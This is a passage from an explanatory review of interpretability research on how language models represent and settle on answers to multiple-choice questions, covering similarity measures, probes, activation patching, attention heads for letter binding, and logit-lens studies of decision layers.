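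*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, when the number of features grows relative to the number of samples. This bias is a serious risk with a hundred questions and states of 4,096 entries, and a debiased version of the formula exists for such cases. Estimates can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can give very small values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons sparsely. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since a model's hidden states can be read in full. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), linear CKA is also sensitive to duplicated features and to unequal scaling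 of features, so a low value need not mean that information has changed.

CKA also has the running-sum problem. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) proved in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that if layers add unrelated updates with the same covariance, the CKA between layer i and a later layer j is i/j. For layers 31 and 32, that is 0.97. In 16 real models, the average CKA between adjacent layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

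Gahtan and colleagues then condensed the similarities between all pairs of layers into an "effective depth". For a 32-layer model, this would be 32 if the layers' hidden states were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. If the hidden states were related but each layer's update to them was unrelated to the other updates, it would be 1.94. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.47, and the same architecture with random weights scored about 1.1. The random network's layers were therefore more alike than the trained model's, even though a random network has no answer to settle on. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between real models and 1.94 to correlations between the layers' updates, and warn against taking a low score as evidence of unused layers.

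Their measurements average the states over all positions in a passage, which creates another distortion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state at the first position was up to 310 times as long as usual, enough to affect the average. Reading only the answer position avoids this distortion.

### Comparing each layer with the last

Early exit saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction. This works only if that prediction matches the full model's, so Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared every layer with the last. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states, the cosine similarity between the logits that the unembedding gives for each state, and the overlap between the ten highest-scoring tokens. They tested eight models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks covering science,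 mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The results cover all the tokens the models generated, so they describe next-token prediction in general, not just the first token of an answer.

In most models, similarity was low in the early layers and increased gradually. It rose earlier and more smoothly in Llama2-7B than in newer models such as Llama-3-8B, where it stayed low through most of the network and climbed steeply near the end. If every layer added an update of equal size in an unrelated direction, the hidden state halfway through the network would already have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the final one. A late climb therefore suggests that the last layers make unusually large changes, which fits the late rise in update size that Csordás and colleagues observed.

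Hidden-state similarity varied little between inputs, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it is largely a property of the model. It is therefore useful for comparing models, but because its curve has nearly the same shape on every question, it can hardly show when the model settled on its answer to a particular question.

The three measures sometimes gave different results. In Qwen2-7B, the cosine between logits stayed low or negative through most layers, while the top-ten overlap increased in later layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, logit similarity was high and steady, but the top ten fluctuated. The paper takes this to mean that GPT-OSS-20B has roughly the right probabilities early and that tokens with similar probabilities keep changing rank.

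Another possible explanation is a large offset shared by all tokens, which could make the logits look similar even when the leading candidate changes. Adding a constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. Suppose "A" and "B" have logits of 3 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 3 at the last. The cosine is 0.6, and adding 10 to all four logits raises it to 0.99. Subtracting the mean logit at each layer before taking the cosine would remove the offset.

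To see how similarity relates to accuracy, Wei and colleagues had each model exit at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final layer's. This is an "oracle" test, since a real early-exit system would not have the final logits in advance. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The table shows the MMLU results.

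| Model | Similarity required | Accuracy with all layers | Accuracy with early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.70 | 41% | 38% | 4.69% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.84 | 76% | 73% | 0.32% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.91 | 54% | 52% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 41% | 39% | 0.10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 | 74% | 69% | 7.26% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.00 | 24% | 24% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-20B lost five points even though every early prediction came from logits with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the final logits. Some of those early predictions must have been different tokens from the final predictions. The thresholds range from 0.70 to 1.00 across models, so a similarity of 0.9 means something different in each model.

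Two hidden states can be very similar and still give different answers. For example, suppose each state has two entries, and the model answers "B" when the second is positive and "A" when it is negative. The states (100, −2) and (100, 2) then give different answers, although their cosine similarity is 0.999. The similarity is high because the first entry, which doesn't affect the answer, is much larger than the second.

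Wei and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "necessary but not sufficient" for early exit. It is not strictly necessary in the two-entry example, because (1, 2) and (100, 2) both favour "B" with a cosine below 0.5. A state can also be informative without resembling the last layer's. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the states from each layer as text embeddings on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, which may be too specialised in predicting the next token.

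### Correct and wrong answers in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses probes and a comparison of correct and wrong answers to test whether questions that mainly require recalling a fact produce different internal patterns from questions that require working something out. It tests Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on four multiple-choice benchmarks. BioMixQA (306 biomedical questions) and SciQ (1,000 school science questions) represent knowledge, while LogiQA (651 logic questions) and MathQA (2,985 mathematical word problems) represent reasoning.

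At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer position to predict the correct option, using five-fold cross-validation. On BioMixQA and SciQ, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On LogiQA and MathQA, where guessing the most common letter scores 0.28 and 0.24, the probes for Llama and OLMo peaked at only 0.29 to 0.34. Accuracy for Qwen began to rise at about layer 20 and reached 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA. The low results show only that these linear probes could not reliably recover the answer at this position.

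The averages make the division between knowledge and reasoning look cleaner than it is. Qwen's best probes beat the baseline by 0.69 on SciQ, 0.22 on BioMixQA, 0.18 on LogiQA and 0.11 on MathQA. BioMixQA tests knowledge, as SciQ does, but its result is much closer to LogiQA's. In the paper's separate accuracy tests with standard prompts, Qwen answered 95% of SciQ questions correctly but only 40% of BioMixQA questions. The strong SciQ result may therefore depend as much on how often the model knows the answer as on the type of question.

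The prompts also differed, but this does not fully explain the gap. The knowledge prompt was just a request for one letter, while the reasoning prompt added instructions about written thinking and ended with an empty thinking section. Wang and colleagues ran every benchmark with both prompts. Averaged over the three models, peak accuracy remained higher on BioMixQA and SciQ with either prompt. With the longer prompt, some attention went to the added instructions, but the share on the question and options hardly changed.

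The similarity comparison used the hidden state at the final token of each question with either the correct answer or a wrong option appended. It took the cosine between the two states and subtracted the average cosine for randomly paired completions from the same benchmark. In all three models, this adjusted similarity was generally lower on the knowledge benchmarks, BioMixQA and SciQ, than on LogiQA and MathQA.

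Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between factual and reasoning questions could come from the wording of the wrong options rather than from how the model processes the questions. Wrong options in factual questions often name a different thing, while those in reasoning questions are often near misses with wording similar to the correct answer. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are different words, but "45 km per hour" and "54 km per hour" end in the same token. The comparison uses the hidden state at the final token, so the states for the second pair start out nearly identical.

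Two other results fit this explanation. The four benchmarks differed most in adjusted similarity in the early layers, where a state mostly encodes the current token. The researchers also measured how many entries of Qwen's early-layer states were close to zero on 24 benchmarks, and found that the ranking of the benchmarks changed considerably once every prompt ended with the same "Answer:". How a text ends can evidently strongly affect readings from its last position.

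Even without this problem, the comparison would be little evidence of a decision. The researcher supplies both answers, so the states come after the point where the model would have chosen. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" gives the same number. It measures how far apart the two states are, but not which answer the model prefers. Comparing two wrong answers would be a useful control. If "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are as far apart as "Sydney" and "Canberra", the distance does not reflect which city is the capital.

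## Where in the prompt the model holds its answer

Most of the readouts so far come from one token position, the final "(" of the Canberra prompt. But the model runs every earlier token through the same layers, and by the end of the line "(D) Perth" it has processed everything it needs to pick Canberra. A curve recorded only at the bracket can show at which layer "B" takes the lead there, but the model may have picked Canberra at an earlier position.

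### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Choosing an option and finding its letter are separate tasks. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named the ability to match an option to its letter "multiple choice symbol binding", now usually shortened to "symbol binding". They reported that this ability varies greatly between models.

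A model can store some of the answers and still fail to bind them to their option letters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU. They scored each question twice, once by the option's letter and once by its text.

| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
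| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model was close to chance with letters and somewhat better with text. It also failed a synthetic task that needed no factual knowledge, only picking the option that matched a random token named in the question.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* isolates binding with a colour-copying task. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours as lettered options. Every model tested could write the colour word when given no options, so errors on the lettered version came from the format. Olmo 7B's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while it was still poor at harder multiple-choice tests.

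### Probes at the options and after them

Wong and colleagues looked for the positions where a model performs each task. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They used 2,365 four-option items from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 100 colour-copying items. In the colour items, they replaced object names with "this object" so that the model could not use remembered facts about bananas or corn. Each prompt put every option on its own line and ended with "Answer: (".

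The first probes read the model's state at the newline after each option. As at the final bracket, anything this state encodes about the option arrived through attention. A binary probe used this state alone to predict whether the preceding option was correct. Wong and colleagues trained the probes on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and kept all the options of a question on the same side of the split. They took the option with the highest of the four scores as the probe's answer.

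The probes' accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end. Without retraining, the same probes picked the right colour on every copying question from layer 12 onwards in Llama and from layer 20 onwards in Qwen. Training on science questions matters because a probe trained on the colour task could have succeeded just by detecting that an option's word had already appeared in the question.

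The paper describes the probes' target both as the correct option and as the option the model will choose. The two should usually agree on easy questions, but the results cannot show which one the option boundaries encode when the model is wrong.

At the newline after "Sydney", the model has not yet read "Canberra", so its state there can contain a verdict on Sydney but not the winner of the whole list. Wong and colleagues therefore trained a second, four-way probe to predict the winning option from the newlines that close the list and the tokens of "Answer: (", which all come after the last option.

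In both models, probes could read the winner at the end of the options by the intermediate layers, but their accuracy there did not keep rising with depth. In the answer prefix, they remained weak until later layers, where their accuracy rose sharply. Wong and colleagues suggest that attention heads had by then copied the winner into the answer prefix, so it no longer had to stay readable at the earlier position.

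"Earlier" refers to both position and depth. In each layer, attention at the bracket uses the previous layer's states at earlier positions. A winner present at the closing newline after layer 15 could therefore reach the bracket in layer 16 at the earliest.

### Permuting the letters

The four-way probe has an ambiguity built into its training. In every ordinary prompt the second option is also option "B", so a probe that outputs "B" may be detecting the second place or the letter. The Canberra prompt can be rearranged to separate them:

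| Version | Options in order | Winner's place | Winner's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne, (D) Perth | second | B |
| Letters moved | (C) Sydney, (D) Canberra, (A) Melbourne, (B) Perth | second | D |
| Texts moved | (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney, (C) Melbourne, (D) Perth | first | A |
| Both moved | (B) Canberra, (A) Sydney, (C) Melbourne, (D) Perth | first | B |

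Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the option letters, left the texts in order, and ran the old probes on the new prompts. If Canberra is still the second option but now has the letter "D", a probe that detects position outputs "B", its label for the second option during training, while a probe that detects the letter outputs "D". They scored the same predictions against both the position and the new letter.

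At the end of the options, the probes still predicted the winner's place well in the middle layers, but their accuracy at predicting its letter collapsed at every layer. In the answer prefix, the late-layer probes predicted the letter with accuracy near its ceiling, but their accuracy for the place collapsed close to the point where the model answers. Accuracy for the letter does not collapse to 0%, because a random reassignment leaves the winner's letter unchanged a quarter of the time, so even a perfect reading of the place would match the letter on about 25% of the questions.

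So the model's state at the end of the list represents something like "the second option", and the letter to print becomes readable later. The test is weaker evidence that the letter is absent at the end of the list, because a probe trained on ordinary prompts can rely on whichever signal is easier to read, position or letter, and may ignore a fainter one. Training a new probe on prompts with shuffled letters would check for a faint letter signal there.

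### What happens when researchers edit these states

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the models use what the probes read. They copied parts of hidden states from a clean prompt into a changed one, in which either the letters or the texts had moved. Their measure, faithfulness, compares the logit z of the clean prompt's answer in three runs:

$$F = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{changed}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{changed}}}$$

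A value of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer's logit.

The first edit replaced only the part of the state that lies along the four-way probe's directions. Faithfulness was negligible at the end of the options and at the word "Answer". It increased at the colon and rose sharply at the final "(", where it exceeded 1. At that position, the edited run gave the clean answer a higher logit than the clean run did.

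Half of the result at the end of the options follows from the design. When only the letters move, Canberra is second in both prompts, so a direction that encodes the place has about the same value in both and the edit changes almost nothing. The case where the texts move is the informative one, because the winner's place changes and the probe can detect it. Restoring the clean value there did not restore the answer.

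The second edit used the binary probe to change the state along a single direction, at the newlines of the two options that had traded letters or texts. The researchers could match newlines by text, copying Canberra's value to Canberra's newline, or by letter, copying the value for "B" to the newline of whichever option is now "B". The table gives the faithfulness of this edit, followed in brackets by the result of copying the whole state.

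| Model | What moved | Matched by text | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | −0.01 (1.02) | 0.87 (0.94) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.72) |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0.00 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.91) |

Changing one number at each of two newlines restored most of the clean answer's logit in Llama and over a third of it in Qwen when the researchers matched options by letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the single direction is coupled to the symbol. A simpler possibility is that the direction encodes only "this option is correct" and nothing about letters. Matching by text would then copy a high value onto a high value, since Canberra is correct in both prompts, so the expected effect would be zero. Matching by letter would mark Sydney as correct, because Sydney now has the letter "B", and the model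 would answer "B". This would produce much the same table, apart from the −0.28, which neither account obviously predicts.

The whole-state results suggest that letters are present at the option boundaries. When only the letters differed between two Llama prompts, copying Canberra's complete newline state from the prompt where it was "B" gave a faithfulness of 1.02. Canberra had the same text and position in both prompts, so the copied state must have contained something about its letter. This is compatible with the permutation test, because each option's newline can encode that option's own letter before any position encodes the winning option's letter.

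The two edits changed different information at different places, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The four-way result suggests that nothing before the answer prefix matters, while the one-direction result suggests that the option boundaries nearly determine the answer. The one-direction edit changed the verdicts on individual options where the model had stored them, and the four-way edit changed a summary of the winner at a position after the list. Both results would follow if later layers use the verdicts and never the summary.

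Wong and colleagues add that the comparison is limited because the edits cover different numbers of directions. The edit that covered more directions failed, so covering too few is not the obvious explanation, although the four-way probe may still have missed the directions that later layers use. The safest interpretation is that Llama and Qwen use the verdicts at the option boundaries and the letter signal at the bracket. It is unclear whether they use the winner that can be read at the end of the list.

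### Attention heads that bring the letter to the last position

Only attention can move a choice from the option lines to the bracket, and several studies have looked for the heads responsible. Lieberum and colleagues gave the earliest detailed account. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, they found that 32 heads and 13 multilayer perceptrons accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter's logit. Among them were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the label of the right option and copy that letter to the output. Preliminary evidence suggested that these heads are guided by others, called content gatherers, which attend from the last position to the text of the correct option.

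An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. In the correct letter heads, the keys at the four labels formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the cluster of the right label. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the clusters represented "first item", "second item" and so on. To test this, they replaced A to D with random capital letters. Their simplified version of the heads, built from ordinary prompts, then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The clusters seem to encode both the place in the list and the familiar letters. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes related "select-and-copy" heads, which select a label by the meaning of its option and copy it to the output.

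*Answer, Assemble, Ace* patched states at the last position only. It found that layer 24 of Olmo 7B Instruct fixes the letter, an effect that depends on a single attention head in that layer. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, however, patching switched the answer decisively only from layer 29. Layer 29 was also the key layer when the winning option was in the same place in both prompts, but one prompt used letters as labels and the other used numbers. The paper suggests that layer 24 may supply the winning option's place and layer 29 the symbol at that place. If so, a settling layer measured at the bracket can depend on how unusual the labels are, even if the model always picks the option at the same layer.

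Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this two-step account directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They paired prompts that differed in both the place of the correct option and the letters labelling the options. If the second prompt's correct option is third and labelled "X", transplanting only its place into the Canberra prompt should make the model answer "C", the label of the third option there. Transplanting only the letter should make it answer "X".

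For each layer, they searched the states at the last token and at the correct letter for a set of directions that behaved in one of these two ways. On ARC-Easy, the best layer for the place gave the predicted answer 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. For the letter, the figures were 94% and 99%. The method learns its directions from examples of the desired behaviour, and the benchmark excludes questions the model gets wrong. The results support separate representations of place and letter when the model answers correctly, but do not show how binding goes wrong.

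*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) connects the heads to the newlines that Wong and colleagues edited. It examines questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong option. In Llama-3 8B, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. At the last position, it attends mainly to the newlines that end the options, whereas Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the labels. Copying only this head's attention pattern from a run without the passage raised the correct option's probability by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for copying its whole output. The passage therefore persuaded the model mostly by changing where this head attends.

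A single direction in the newline states largely controls which option gets the head's attention. When Sun and colleagues raised one option's value along this direction in the head's keys, the model chose that option more often. This worked in Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, and random directions had almost no effect. The head also contributes when new evidence justifies a change of answer. On 500 pairs of questions where extra context makes an unanswerable question answerable, copying the head's output from the run with that context was alone enough to change Llama's answer in 44.6% of cases. For the strongest head in Qwen3 4B, the figure was only 6%.

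This mechanism would explain the results of both edits by Wong and colleagues. Changing one number at an option's newline would redirect a head that compares those newlines. Rewriting the winner's identity after the last option need not change the numbers at the other three, so the head would attend to the same place as before. The connection is an inference, because the two studies used different models and estimated their directions differently. A researcher could test it by applying the one-direction edit while holding these heads' attention fixed. If the explanation is right, most of the effect should disappear.

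### Answer positions in questions the model writes

A model answering the Canberra question can't identify the correct option's position until it has read the options, but a model writing such a question could choose that position in advance. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) looked for signs of such planning in 10 language models and 5 vision-language models. All of them placed correct answers unevenly. Llama models favoured "A" on most tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards "B", and nearly all models used "D" too rarely.

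They then trained small neural-network probes on hidden states from the question text, before the model had written any options. The probes predicted the correct answer's eventual position among the options better than chance and better than always guessing the most common position. Predictions were usually best near the end of the question.

This does not have to come from a plan. The models wrote 40 questions on a topic in one run, and in the main probing experiment they were told to balance the answers across the four letters. The earlier answers could therefore help predict the next one. The subject is another cue, since most models tended to put the right answer under "A" in mathematics.

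The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the model's states. Tang and colleagues took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had put the answer under "A". While the model was generating the question, they added a vector pointing from the average "A" state to the average "B" state at the second-to-last token of the question text. At layer 13, the strongest setting moved 22.2% of the answers to "B", compared with about 8 to 10% for random vectors of the same length.

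In some of these cases, steering also changed the question. For example, the model originally generated a question about the world's largest desert, with the Sahara as option "A". After steering, it generated one about the largest continent, with Asia as option "B". A vector that changes the subject can therefore change the correct answer's letter as a side effect. Tang and colleagues describe their results as evidence of implicit, planning-like mechanisms and say that they do not establish explicit planning.

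### Recording more than the last token

Suppose that at the final bracket of the Canberra prompt, "B" takes the lead at layer 24 and keeps it through the last layer. This result covers only that position. Before calling layer 24 the layer where the model chose Canberra, a researcher should also record the states at the newline after each option and at every token between the list and the bracket. The same forward pass already computes all these states.

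The logit lens works poorly at earlier positions in the prompt. At a newline, the unembedding scores candidates for the next token, such as the bracket that opens the next option, so a low score for "B" at that position is not evidence about which answer the model has chosen. Probes and patching are better suited to these positions.

The researcher should then run all four versions of the prompt from the table above. Moving only the letters changes the winner's letter but not its place. Moving only the texts changes both, so a readout that changes in that version could be following either one. Moving the letters and texts together keeps the winner's letter as "B" but changes its place. A signal follows the letter if it stays the same when both move but changes when only the letters move.

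Patching can use the same versions, by copying states after layer 10 from the version with the texts moved, where the answer is "A", into the original run, first at the bracket only and then at the option newlines only. If patching the newlines changes the answer to "A" and patching the bracket does not, the information that determines the letter is still at the options at that depth. The model could then have largely made its choice even though the letter curve at the bracket is flat.

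## Leads that last and leads that later layers reverse

The curve at the final bracket of the Canberra prompt can be hard to interpret even when it is far from flat. "B" might jump ahead at one layer and stay there, or "A" might lead for ten layers before "B" overtakes it. Experiments on both patterns mostly support weaker descriptions than the ones researchers often use, which are "commitment" for a lasting jump and "change of mind" for a lost lead.

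### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal make the strongest claim about lasting leads, arguing that each model has a fixed layer at which its answer is settled. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-3.3-2B on 100 questions from each of four datasets, cutting every question to four answer options. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining several facts, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions.

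For each question, they noted the option that the model ranked top at the last layer. They then used the logit lens to find that option's rank among the four at every earlier layer. An option picked at random would have an average rank of 2.5, and the final answer's rank at the last layer is 1 by definition. The hard decision layer is the one where the average rank of the final answer falls the most. (The printed formula subtracts the ranks in the wrong order and would find the largest rise, so anyone reusing the method should follow the text.) The results for CommonsenseQA were:

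| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Average rank before | Average rank at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.73 |

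The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the first two accuracy columns describe single layers or averages over all the layers on either side. If they are averages, the three models that improved further by the end may have lower accuracy at the layer itself than the columns show.

The layer's position changed little between conditions. It was the same on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and on three of the four in Llama and Granite. On QASC, it did not change in Qwen and Llama when the questions had three or five options, or when Arabic or Roman numerals replaced the letters. Fine-tuning these two models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset changed it in only one of eight cases. In a smaller test on mathematical word problems, where Qwen wrote out its answers, the top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25, but less clearly.

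### Does the layer mark a commitment?

Some layer always has the largest fall in average rank, so finding one proves little. If the average rank declined steadily from 2.5 to 1 over 36 layers, it would fall by about 0.04 at each layer, and small random differences would decide which fall was the largest. A better test is how much of the remaining distance to rank 1 the largest fall covers. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's average rank fell by 1.41 at layer 25, when it was only 1.42 away from rank 1. Only Qwen came close to covering the remaining distance in a single step. Its largest fall covered 94 to 99% of that distance across the four datasets, compared with 54 to 68% in Mistral, 44 to 69% in Llama and 34 to 60% in Granite.

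The reported standard deviations allow an estimate of how many questions were still open, meaning that another option ranked above the final answer. Qwen's average rank of 1.01 on CommonsenseQA has a standard deviation of 0.10, as it would if the final answer ranked first on 99 questions and second on one. The same calculation gives 4 to 7 open questions out of 100 on each of Qwen's other datasets. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97 with a standard deviation of 1.05, so about 47 to 61 of the 100 questions must have been open. On Llama's other three datasets, roughly a third were open.

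Those questions would not count as settled under a stricter definition. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* defines commitment as the first point in a written response where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and keeps the lead afterwards. Applied to layers instead of tokens, this definition gives the settling layer of a single question, with a minimum margin added.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest saving computation by removing the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 43.75% of the model in Llama. But if the middle accuracy column in their results is for layer 18 itself, stopping there would lower Llama's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.63 on CommonsenseQA, from 0.74 to 0.59 on QASC and from 0.59 to 0.45 on MMLU-Pro. Qwen would lose at most three points. They also warn that the final layers may be essential when the prompt's format differs.

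The exceptions on SuperGPQA also weaken the claim that the layer is fixed. Llama's layer was 23 on this dataset and moved to 18 after fine-tuning, while Granite's was 33 instead of 32. The largest falls were small, 0.53 ranks in Llama and 0.38 in Granite, so a few questions could have decided which layer had the largest fall. Resampling the 100 questions many times would show how much the layer varies with the sample.

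On some questions, the lens could already pick out the right option before the layer where the model is said to choose it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe accuracy before that layer as close to the 25% expected by chance, but it was 45% for Mistral on CommonsenseQA and 43% for Llama on QASC when the options had Arabic numerals.

The paper also reports that the larger models had their hard decision layer at a shallower relative depth, from 56% in Llama to 80% in Granite. With only four models, each from a different family, this could easily be a coincidence, since four randomly ordered depths would show this pattern one time in 24.

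### A letter may arrive after the choice

The best evidence against treating layer 25 as the point where Qwen chooses an answer comes from changing the option labels from letters to Roman numerals. On the same QASC questions and options, accuracy rose from 0.70 at layer 25 to 0.72 at the final layer with letters, but from 0.57 to 0.77 with Roman numerals. Either Qwen had not yet chosen an option by layer 25, or it had and the later layers were still working out which label to print.

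A sudden rise may therefore mark the point where the answer enters the coordinates that the unembedding reads. The experiments on option newlines and attention heads suggest that a model can pick an option's content at earlier positions, and that attention can then copy the letter to the final bracket. A layer that copies in the letter would produce a sharp rise at the same depth on every dataset, regardless of the number of options, and light fine-tuning would probably not move it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that the layer is unlikely to store knowledge because its position is constant, and suggest that later layers are devoted to selecting among the options. Copying a letter would explain the constant position equally well, and they ran no interventions that could distinguish the two explanations.

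*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar delay on a different task, studying how the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B represents emotions. The accuracy of probes for the emotion levelled off at layer 20. In 90 runs, the word for the target emotion first entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at a median of layer 23. So probes could read the emotion before its name ranked highly. This three-layer gap depends on the cut-off, since a top-500 criterion would give an earlier layer for the word.

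A preference between answers can also appear before the signal labelled "commitment". *Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies how models silently pick a side, compared three readouts on 30 items. Under the logit lens, a preference between the first tokens of the two possible answers appeared at a median layer of 4.5. The direction used to measure commitment separated the answers only at layer 11, and a version based on attention alone did so at layer 15. The paper concludes that its commitment direction lies downstream of the token preference. Whether a "commitment" layer comes before or after the choice therefore depends on what researchers measure there.

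### Common words first, then the options

The hard decision layer study covers little of what happens before the jump. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used tuned lenses to examine the earlier layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They call the pattern they found "guess-then-refine".

In the first test, the models received passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at a random point. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens in the language, such as "the", made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the output. Roughly 80% of the common tokens that led at the first layer had lost the lead by the output. Leading tokens from outside the thousand most common almost always lost it.

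By this measure, later layers usually reverse early leads. But the early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues explain that without context, the best strategy is to predict common words. The same is true of a lens trained to match the model's output from a state that contains little information. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that an early tuned lens can consist mostly of a constant that favours common tokens. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens lead in the early layers instead, though Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's poor fit there.

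To check for a bias in the lens's training, they cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, but "the" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the loss overweights common words, though the test covers only one token. Fitting a lens with only the constant would show how many of the guesses depend on the hidden state.

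The researchers then gave the models four tasks with fixed answers, each with four worked examples in the prompt. For MMLU the answers were the letters A to D, and for film reviews they were "positive" and "negative". The valid answers rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in the first half of the network, then changed places with one another. On MMLU, Pythia's leading letter kept switching, though it tended to be "A" in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" ranked first on average until almost the last layer.

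Gupta and colleagues describe this later phase as reasoning between the options. But the average ranks show only that the order changes, which could also happen if the letters are almost tied. The long lead for "positive" looks more like a default than a judgment of each review, because it appears in an average over reviews of both kinds. A reversal from "positive" to "negative" on one review may mean only that the evidence eventually outweighed the default.

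### Patching a sentiment state into an MMLU question

Gupta and colleagues tested the two phases without a lens by copying the hidden state at the answer position of a film-review prompt into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. They recorded whether the model then answered with a letter, with "positive" or "negative", or with something else. Pythia still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer past a certain depth.

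The experiment confirms that the state at the answer position comes to determine which set of answers the model uses. Before the transition, later layers can still attend to the MMLU prompt and produce a letter. After it, they no longer replace the imported answer set.

This result does not confirm that the model weighs the options in the second half. It would be the same whether the imported state already contained the finished answer "positive" or only the instruction to choose between two words. To find out when the model picks a particular letter, the researchers would need to patch between two MMLU questions with different answers, much as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* did.

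The patching results can also be used to check the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition layer as the first where the valid answers fill the top places in the lens's ranking (the top four for MMLU). On average, this layer matched the change in the patched outputs in GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where invalid answers such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter stayed among the top tokens and delayed the predicted transition. The model had already narrowed its output to the right kind of answer, but the researchers' list of valid tokens was too strict to include these tokens.

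### What a losing candidate might have been

When a candidate answer leads in the middle layers but loses by the output, the model may have believed it, in the limited sense that it would give this answer if nothing else in the prompt led it to a different one. The model may instead have considered the candidate, meaning that it computed it and used it to reach a different output. Or the candidate may only have been associated with the prompt, scoring highly because it is a common word or because the prompt mentions it. All three can produce the same curve of scores across layers, so distinguishing them requires experiments that change the prompt or the hidden states.

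### False examples in the prompt

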